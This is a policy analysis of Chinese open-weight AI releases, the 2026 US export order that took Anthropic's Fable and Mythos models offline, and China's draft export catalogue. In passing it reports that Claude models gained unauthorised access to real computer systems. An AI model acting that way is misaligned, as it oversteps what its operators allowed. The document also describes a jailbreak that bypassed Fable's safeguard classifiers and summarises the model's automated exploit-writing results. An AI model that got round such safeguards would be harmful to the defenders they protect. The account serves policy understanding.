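The number of releases fits this account. Chinese organisations had published 32 open models by 2022 and 337 by 2025, according to Luong's analysis of figures from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese government claims many more, and totals depend heavily on whether they include modified versions of other people's models. The government had backed open-source AI since 2017, so its support alone cannot explain a boom that began after ChatGPT appeared.

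State subsidies have made the boom easier to sustain. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud computing costs of training, and some have offered data centres discounts of up to 50 percent on electricity. The authorities also subsidise the use of models through APIs. These measures lower costs for closed models too. Support specifically for open models is smaller and more local. For instance, Beijing's city government wanted three to five advanced base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged developers to open-source large models.

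Alibaba's promise to open Qwen 3.8 is the strongest candidate for a release influenced by politics, since it came two days after Xi's speech. According to The Strategist, the speech was the likely reason. But Alibaba also had a commercial reason, because Moonshot had launched K3 only three days before the promise and was about to give away a stronger model. It is better established that Alibaba kept earlier flagships closed under the same official policy, apparently without penalty.

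The state could do more to stop open releases than it has done to require them, and in 2026 the Ministry of Commerce talked with companies about limits on the most advanced models. Companies might also withhold their best models for commercial reasons. In March 2024, before Moonshot published any of its Kimi models, its founder Yang Zhilin said that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational", and that laggards were more likely to do it. By August 2025 he described openness as partly a belief and partly a way to find customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on Kimi K2. Alex He expects Chinese companies to protect their weights more closely if they catch up. Kimi K3 was still behind the best American models when Moonshot published it, so no Chinese company has yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of the world's strongest model.

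## The United States in 2026: the order on foreign access to Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations and did not plan to put it on general sale. In June the US government barred foreigners from the next version, Mythos 5, and from Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

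### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute the model's skill at breaking into computers to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this. To test the model, they put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to read, run and debug the code. They gave each copy of the model a different file so that many copies wouldn't find the same flaw, starting with the files Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

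A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old error that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

The bigger change was in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes from level 1 to level 5, at which an attacker takes full control. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also caused ten crashes at level 5, where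 Opus 4.6 had caused none.

Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. This is close to the harm Seger and colleagues warned of in 2023, that models could give novices a specialist's abilities. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name exploit writing as a primary reason for the limited release. They were most concerned that the model could combine small steps into a complete attack.

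Carlini and colleagues expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as automated testing tools had done, but thought attackers might benefit first. At the time, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found. The restriction was meant to give maintainers time to patch the flaws, much like the adaptation buffer that Toner recommends.

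### From 50 organisations to the public

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) allowed 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain such software could also use it for this purpose. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

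Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as had them. It wanted a version for general use to serve them, but this required safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

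A week later Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past the first blocks would still be some way from anything useful to an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

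### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any “foreign person”, even one inside the United States. The term covers anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, including people working in the country on temporary visas.

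The Bureau of Industry and Security uses such an "is informed" letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the bureau to require licences when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

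Lutnick said he was concerned that foreign military intelligence services could obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters story in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not explain what those services might do with the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also finds it odd that Lutnick relied on a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict access by citizens of every country except the United States.

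Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A payment card or internet address may show roughly where a customer is, but not the customer's citizenship. Business customers made the problem harder because many had connected the models to internal tools and automated agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might need a licence if its foreign employees reached a controlled model even indirectly through such a system. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told users to expect to have to prove their citizenship, LBC reported.

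After the shutdown, Dragos and Cisco, two of the early testers, kept their access to Mythos Preview, an older version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

### The dispute over the evidence

The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The bypass therefore posed almost no marginal risk.

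Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them by the same standard. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one,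 according to S&P Global (2026).

Officials had reasons to worry beyond the Amazon report. Fable contained the full abilities of Mythos, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour at once. A small bypass three days after launch was weak evidence that one was near, but officials could not be sure of that on that Friday afternoon. They could restore access to a hosted model within days, but they could not undo an intrusion into a power company. Mayer Brown criticises the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

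That argument justifies a short pause better than it justifies an order that singled out foreigners. A pause for all users would have covered the same danger, and officials could have asked for one first, though they may have felt that they had. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's “recklessness” in responding to the government's concerns. However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

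Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The public record does not show whether this dispute affected the decision in June.

### How the government lifted the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had made “significant progress” with the government and had promised to work with it on future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

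Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless programming work more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Their finding about the old safeguards makes the original order harder to explain on technical grounds.

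The company also promised to let the government test new models and their safeguards before release when they advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
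- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easily others could discover it

The first of these is the same as marginal risk. The Amazon finding would have scored close to zero on it, so an agreed scale might have prevented the dispute.

The government also influenced releases without issuing orders. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. An executive order of 2 June had invited this kind of voluntary cooperation, and the order against Anthropic gave other developers an obvious reason to agree. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. Lutnick gave up none of the legal powers he had claimed.

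### Who could use Mythos at the end of 2026

The public still gets Fable, and approved users get Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, opened Mythos 5.1 to security teams through three levels of access, with fewer safeguards for those the company approves. Project Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access. Organisations can apply for any level. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for the first, Defense Access, according to Anthropic's support pages. This partly answers the worry that volunteers would never count as defenders, although the company still decides who qualifies.

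The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is also open to approved life scientists through a separate programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than the planned price of Mythos Preview. By default, the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. On 30 November it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified security teams in the American public sector could use the model through Amazon's government cloud service.

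Anthropic's rules now depend mainly on who the applicant is and what work they do. These criteria match the danger better than nationality does, because being Canadian or American does not determine whether someone protects hospital networks or extorts money from hospitals.

### A line based on nationality

The 2025 diffusion rule restricted who could hold model weights but permitted hosted access. The June order applied even to users who would never hold the weights, such as a bank in Brazil or a Brazilian engineer in Chicago on a temporary visa.

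The order depended on a new reading of the word "export". In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export, if the customer received no underlying technology. Members of Congress had since proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

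The government could reply that hosted access leaks technology through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Skilled people can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The analogy is legally sound but less persuasive as policy, because automated queries can copy a model's abilities on a large scale. Even so, limiting the volume and pattern of queries would address distillation more directly than banning all foreigners.

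A nationality test is also easy for its main targets to evade. An intelligence service can use a stolen account or pay an American to open one, while honest foreign customers are shut out. A user's nationality also has no bearing on what a model does by mistake. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

The 2025 rule set the same numerical threshold for every developer. Lutnick named two models from one company and published no threshold, so a competitor could not tell whether its next model would be covered. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could list the technical features that concern it in an existing temporary category of the export rules.

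Both American policies were strictest with the models that were easiest to control. Lutnick could withdraw Fable from the whole world in an evening because only Anthropic held the weights. If Anthropic had published them, American export rules would probably no longer have applied, and no one could have shut the model off.

### What the order cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access for 18 days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most users could switch to a weaker one, but companies that had built products around Fable had to rebuild them or wait. The loss was more serious for security teams, which had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

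ENISA's experience gives Europeans who want to depend less on American AI a strong argument. The agency helps EU countries defend their networks, and it lost a defensive tool because of an American decision unrelated to its own conduct. American organisations also got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners. A European ministry running a somewhat weaker model on its own machines would have had no interruption.

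Z.ai released an open-weight model a day after the cut-off. It must have trained the model well before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, so the order did not cause the release. But the order gave Z.ai an ideal moment to offer foreign customers a model that no government could withdraw.

### Three bills on blocking releases

Anthropic supported government control in principle, saying on the day of the order that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals for such a power, none of which has become law. The AI publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

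Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

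A regulator could block a hosted model after launch, as Lutnick did, but it would have to stop an open-weight model before the weights are published. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is therefore the only one of these powers that could reliably keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading. It is also the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because requiring permission to publish weights would resemble the licensing of encryption source code that a federal appeals panel rejected in 1999, in an opinion the court later withdrew.

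None of the three bills could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the lag of open-weight models in the British cyber tests of July 2026.

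## The debate in China over which models should stay closed

American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but the Chinese government could do so through legislation or less formal pressure, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. In the first half of 2026, Chinese legal scholars who were advising the government, but not speaking for it, proposed rules for when it should step in, and officials began to discuss limits with companies.

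### Three tiers and a negative list

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting the technology into three tiers.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and export controls |
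| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle no open release, or a limited one within a strictly controlled scope |

A model like Kimi K3 would presumably fall into the middle tier. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so an export licence for such a model would amount to permission to publish it, and the security assessment would have to come first.

The top tier is harder to put into practice. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to domestic use, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times that draws on a summary in an official journal of the court. Because published weights cross borders, domestic use would have to mean hosted access for Chinese customers or secure copies held by a few organisations.

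Neither account gives a numerical boundary between the tiers. The court's involvement drew official attention to the idea, but the proposal was still Chen's.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants the government to restrict models by capability, using a negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish. According to Cheung and Wang, the list would cover any model whose weights could help someone make part of a biological or chemical weapon, and any whose release would let people uncover vulnerabilities in computer systems. A major project of the National Social Science Fund supported the research, but that does not make Huang's recommendation state policy.

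Huang's list could catch a small, specialised biology model that a size threshold would miss. Its weakness is the criterion on vulnerabilities, which, read literally, would bar most strong programming models, including many that add little to what attackers already have. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' tasks in June, Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable. Officials would need to add a test of severity or marginal risk.

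Zhang Huibin, the Chongqing law professor who hopes that models will carry Chinese rules abroad, is enthusiastic about open weights but also favours tiered regulation. In a June 2026 article, Zhang and Xu Lei argue that China has three strategic reasons to open weights, which are to spread its technology, protect its sovereignty and take advantage of legal rules. They complain that developers call their models open source but attach licence terms that depart from the traditional spirit of open source. They propose combining legal regulation with shared infrastructure and governance by the open-source community.

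Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who has also argued for tiers, led the group that drafted a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. The text has no legal force and is described in its full title as an expert draft for suggestions. It came out of the academy's own research, not a request from the State Council or the national legislature's Standing Committee. The government is working on its own legislation and said on 27 May 2026 that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to a weekly bulletin on China's internet industry. Scholars could therefore try to influence the government's bill, although no text had been published for them to amend.

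### Tang Jie's two legs

In May 2025 Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who co-founded Z.ai, had already written in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that China should walk on the “two legs” of open and closed source. In the same sentence, Tang called for equal weight on serving the ecosystem of developers and protecting national security. Tang did not say which models should be closed, or explicitly match open source with the ecosystem and closed source with security, though that is a natural reading.

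The essay also argued that China must control its own base models so that foreigners could not cut off important industries. A closed Chinese model would meet that need as well as an open one, provided its owner was reliable.

By July 2026 Tang was putting more weight on openness. In an internal memo described in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Tang wrote that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible, and that safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Z.ai had a commercial interest in this view because it had won much of its foreign audience with open models. The company was also taking part in talks with the government about restricting open models.

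### Reasons to leave the weights open

Some people who worry about open weights also see reasons to keep them. At the court's roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the concern that nobody can recall published weights or trace where they go, but also described open weights as “digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty”.

Zhang and Xu connect publishing model weights with sovereignty because only a copy of the weights frees a Chinese user from dependence on any supplier, foreign or domestic. A private copy would do this too, but publication gives thousands of smaller organisations the same protection without requiring them to negotiate a contract.

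Another argument in the article does depend on publication. Zhang and Xu observe that American export rules do not cover published weights, so Chinese models can spread worldwide and the United States finds this hard to block. By restricting publication, China would voluntarily give up that advantage.

The most direct answer to the security worry is still the Z.ai engineer's point that few people can run the largest models and the United States already has better ones. The first part of this argument weakens as hardware gets cheaper, and the second no longer holds if a Chinese company overtakes the Americans. The argument also doesn't justify publishing a small model with a dangerous speciality, which Huang's list would prevent.

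### The ministry's talks with companies

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present. Reuters attributed all of this to anonymous sources, and some details to only one of them.

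| What Reuters reported | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Talks covered overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| Limits might apply to closed models and to more open ones | Two |
| The scope was unsettled, and limits might cover only future models | Two |
| Leaking or stealing proprietary AI technology might become an offence under national security law | One |
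| New rules might restrict who can fund Chinese AI start-ups | One |

The two agencies and three companies did not answer Reuters' questions. Cheung and Wang also describe the meetings, but they cite Reuters, so their article is not independent confirmation. Reuters could not establish how the limits would work or whether they would take effect.

Limits on closed models would have gone further than the draft MOFCOM published in October, which does not restrict hosted access. By mid-August, possible limits on open models had not stopped the largest releases. Moonshot published K3's weights less than three weeks after the Reuters story, and Webster reports that Alibaba, which had been in the talks, resumed publishing the weights of its “Max” models with Qwen 3.8. Both releases are consistent with what the sources said, that any restriction might apply only to future models.

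Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos to attack weaknesses in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has publicly called for China to build its own Mythos. Building one would make the dilemma harder, because publishing it would also give it to criminals who attack Chinese systems. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might then “make the same calculation as the US” and judge these models too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

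### Manus, investment and travel

The government had meanwhile acted to keep companies and engineers at home. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the authorities tightened control over overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. Unnamed sources told Reuters that investigators were also examining whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. The Straits Times reported that China had extended travel restrictions to leading AI specialists at private companies.

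The order to Meta and the June rules are government decisions, unlike the scholars' tiers. They conflict with open release less than they seem to. Someone who downloads K3 gets a finished model, but not the training data, the failed experiments or the people who know how to build the next one, so a state can allow the model's release and still keep the rest.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies finds it unclear whether the talk of controls comes from fear of AI that escapes human direction or from fear of losing know-how. China's decision to block the sale of a start-up and its limits on engineers' travel protect know-how, but they would not stop a criminal from misusing a published model. The state's actions before October therefore suggest more concern about losing know-how, although officials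 could have had both concerns.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi's speech of 17 July was the most authoritative statement on the subject. Most of the attention went to its call to encourage open source and openness, a slogan from the government's 2017 AI plan. As Webster notes, that plan appeared within days of the Google paper that led to large language models, so its drafters cannot have been thinking of those models' weights.

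The sentence belongs to the first of four recommendations. In the second, Xi called for AI to be “secure and controllable” and to stay under human control, and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use. The other two dealt with cultural diversity and global governance. Later in the speech he said China gives great weight to safety and security as it develops AI. The Chinese text uses a standard formula that gives development and security equal weight.

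“Controllable” has several meanings in Chinese policy. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, the word referred loosely in the 2010s to the state's control over AI technology. In the early 2020s, policy documents began to refer explicitly to human control, and the word is now also applied to industrial systems. Sheehan also cautions against assuming that “emergency response” means preparing for runaway AI, since China's first technical document on emergency response for generative models mainly addressed risky content. A demand for controllable AI could justify using Chinese chips as readily as reviewing models before release.

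Xi also asked countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, which Sheehan takes as a dig at the United States. The request was in tension with the Reuters story from ten days earlier, in which a source said Chinese officials were discussing making AI leaks a national security offence.

Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying that “a man of wisdom adapts to changes” and called for constant improvement of measures against loss of control. According to Arcesati, this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi set no condition for publishing or withholding a model, but he left room to change policy.

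### How specialists read the speech

According to The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the *Wall Street Journal* and others took the speech as an endorsement of open-source models. Specialists on Chinese policy were more cautious and disagreed about how much had been decided.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw the speech's line on open models as a restatement of existing policy. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had contained a very similar line. He had expected a fully committed leadership to give a stronger endorsement, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries. The closing passage on adapting to change added to his doubt. Sheehan called these first impressions, and The Strategist reports that he also thinks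 open source has too many political advantages for the Party to drop it.

Webster, who edits Stanford University's DigiChina project, puts more weight on the pairing of openness with control. Xi declared in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on the two. On this reading, the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. In December 2025, Meinhardt, Webster and their colleagues had warned that state support for open weights might not last.

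The Strategist article predicts that open and closed models will coexist, and reads Xi's slogan as broad enough to allow both. It suggests that a frontier model of unprecedented power would be the most likely to stay closed, particularly if China overtook the United States. The article gives little basis for judging when such restrictions might come.

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in August, make the strongest claim. They conclude that the government is “converging” on tiered governance, with free release of basic capabilities, security review for frontier ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Besides the scholars and the Reuters report, they cite Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, which was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience by late July. The account is closer to the government than a law professor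 is, but its explanation doesn't show that the government has adopted the idea. Cheung and Wang acknowledge that the system was still only under discussion among scholars and Party media.

Webster's reading best fits the evidence available in August, because companies were still publishing their largest models and no rule prohibited this. The October draft then moved towards the tiers that Cheung and Wang had predicted, though with automatic licences for open releases instead of the security review they expected. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China had made a more modest forecast in DigiChina's collection. She expected open source to survive, but with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

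### What might lead the government to restrict release

Webster doubts the common view among foreign observers that the Party will act once open models help dissidents. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance whichever model they use, and developers build some political restrictions into the weights. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require hardware worth millions of dollars.

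Cyberattacks are a more likely cause. A joint American and British analysis found leading Chinese models well behind the best American ones in offensive cyber skills, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If someone used a Chinese model to cause a disaster, China's reputation could suffer too, and Webster recalls the recriminations over Covid. But an attacker would need skills and resources as well as the weights, since Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos also took expert staff and a great deal of computing power. Chinese officials already regard their networks as exposed to American spies, so one more hacking tool may alarm them less.

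A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might also persuade them, but they would still have other options, such as requiring developers to filter the training data or strengthen refusals.

China's lag behind American developers gives its government some time. Chinese experts told Webster that American developers would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, so officials could watch the consequences and block a Chinese release. Mythos was announced in April 2026, and the common estimate that leading Chinese open models trail American ones by about six months implied a Chinese counterpart around October. This approach would fail if a Chinese company reached a dangerous capability first.

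## China's draft export catalogue of October 2026

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to CSET, it is one of three main documents that set out the country's export controls. The other two cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The government has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and in July 2025 it added methods for making lithium-ion batteries.

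On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a further revision in Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26.

### A draft list and a registration duty already in force

The list is only a proposal, and its thresholds do not oblige anyone to get a licence until a final version takes effect. The ministries invited comments until 15 November on the choice of technologies, the thresholds, the controls and the exemptions. As of 28 October they had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which draws on the draft's technical annex.

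They do oblige exporters to register. Since 16 October, a company has had to register on a MOFCOM website before it exports any technology on the draft list, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It includes exports that were under way but unfinished on that date. China's Ministry of Commerce requires registration when:

- a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
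- a company licenses a technology in China for use abroad
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology in China
- the ministry specifically asks for it

The third item covers much more than ordinary technology sales. It could apply to a takeover like Meta's purchase of Manus if the technology was still in China. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), expects consequences for cross-border investment and corporate deals, particularly in drug development.

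The form covers the exporter and recipient, the technology's destination and purpose, and the value of the export. It suits a contract between two companies better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement describes no approval step, so registering amounts to giving the government notice. That notice is still useful, because the government can stop an open release only before the weights are published.

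Two developers registered within six days. Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* reprints a post of 22 October by Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV commentary account, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed the registration and then openly released their technology and licensed it overseas. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an English version in which the companies “obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights”. The Chinese sentence mentions no grant of rights, although the English wording suggests official permission.

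MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. For DeepSeek, the only evidence is the state-linked post.

### Three tests for large models

The draft restricts a large model if it meets any one of three tests:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
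- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The first figure matches the one in the American rule of 2025, and Chinese developers appear to be well below it. The table uses the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. Its last two rows are illustrations for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, trained on 30 trillion tokens. One row assumes the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion out of 671 billion), and the other assumes the higher share of Qwen3-235B-A22B.

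| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 percent |
| Qwen3-Max (Luong's figure) | not given | not given | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 15 percent |
| K3-sized model, DeepSeek's share | 154 billion | 30 trillion | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 28 percent |
| K3-sized model, Qwen's share | 262 billion | 30 trillion | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 47 percent |

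If the model had the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek's, the developer would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The formula omits some later stages of training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, so the true totals could be higher. The gap may also close soon. If the compute used in the largest Chinese training run tripled each year from the level of Qwen3-Max, it would pass 10²⁶ in about 21 months.

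For now, the number of parameters is the most important test. K3 has more than two trillion, and TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. The two-trillion limit must refer to total parameters, since almost no model would exceed it in active parameters.

Total parameters are a particularly poor guide to the strength of Chinese models, because so many use the mixture-of-experts design. Suppose one company trains a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. Another trains a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 190 billion of them active, on 40 trillion tokens. The second model takes eight times as much computing to train and is probably much stronger, but only the first exceeds the limit. A developer could also avoid the rule by stopping at 1.99 trillion parameters.

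### A place in the global top ten

A ranking does not go out of date as a fixed number does, because the standard rises as models improve. The American rule's comparison with the best published model works in a similar way. A ranking could also cover a strong model that falls just under the limits on size and computing. But the draft leaves so much unspecified that a company may be unable to tell whether its model qualifies.

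The annex's definition, as Token Runner reports it, does not specify which evaluations count as mainstream. A general leaderboard that includes the best American closed models might have few Chinese entries in its top ten, while the top ten of one limited to open-weight models might be almost entirely Chinese. Other leaderboards rank models on narrow tasks such as translation or describing videos. If a small model came eighth in the world at translation, a literal reading of the definition would restrict it along with much larger models.

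It is also unclear how to count entries. Leaderboards often list one model several times, at different settings for how long it reasons. If three American developers each had four entries at the top, a Chinese model just behind them would rank thirteenth, or fourth if each company were counted once.

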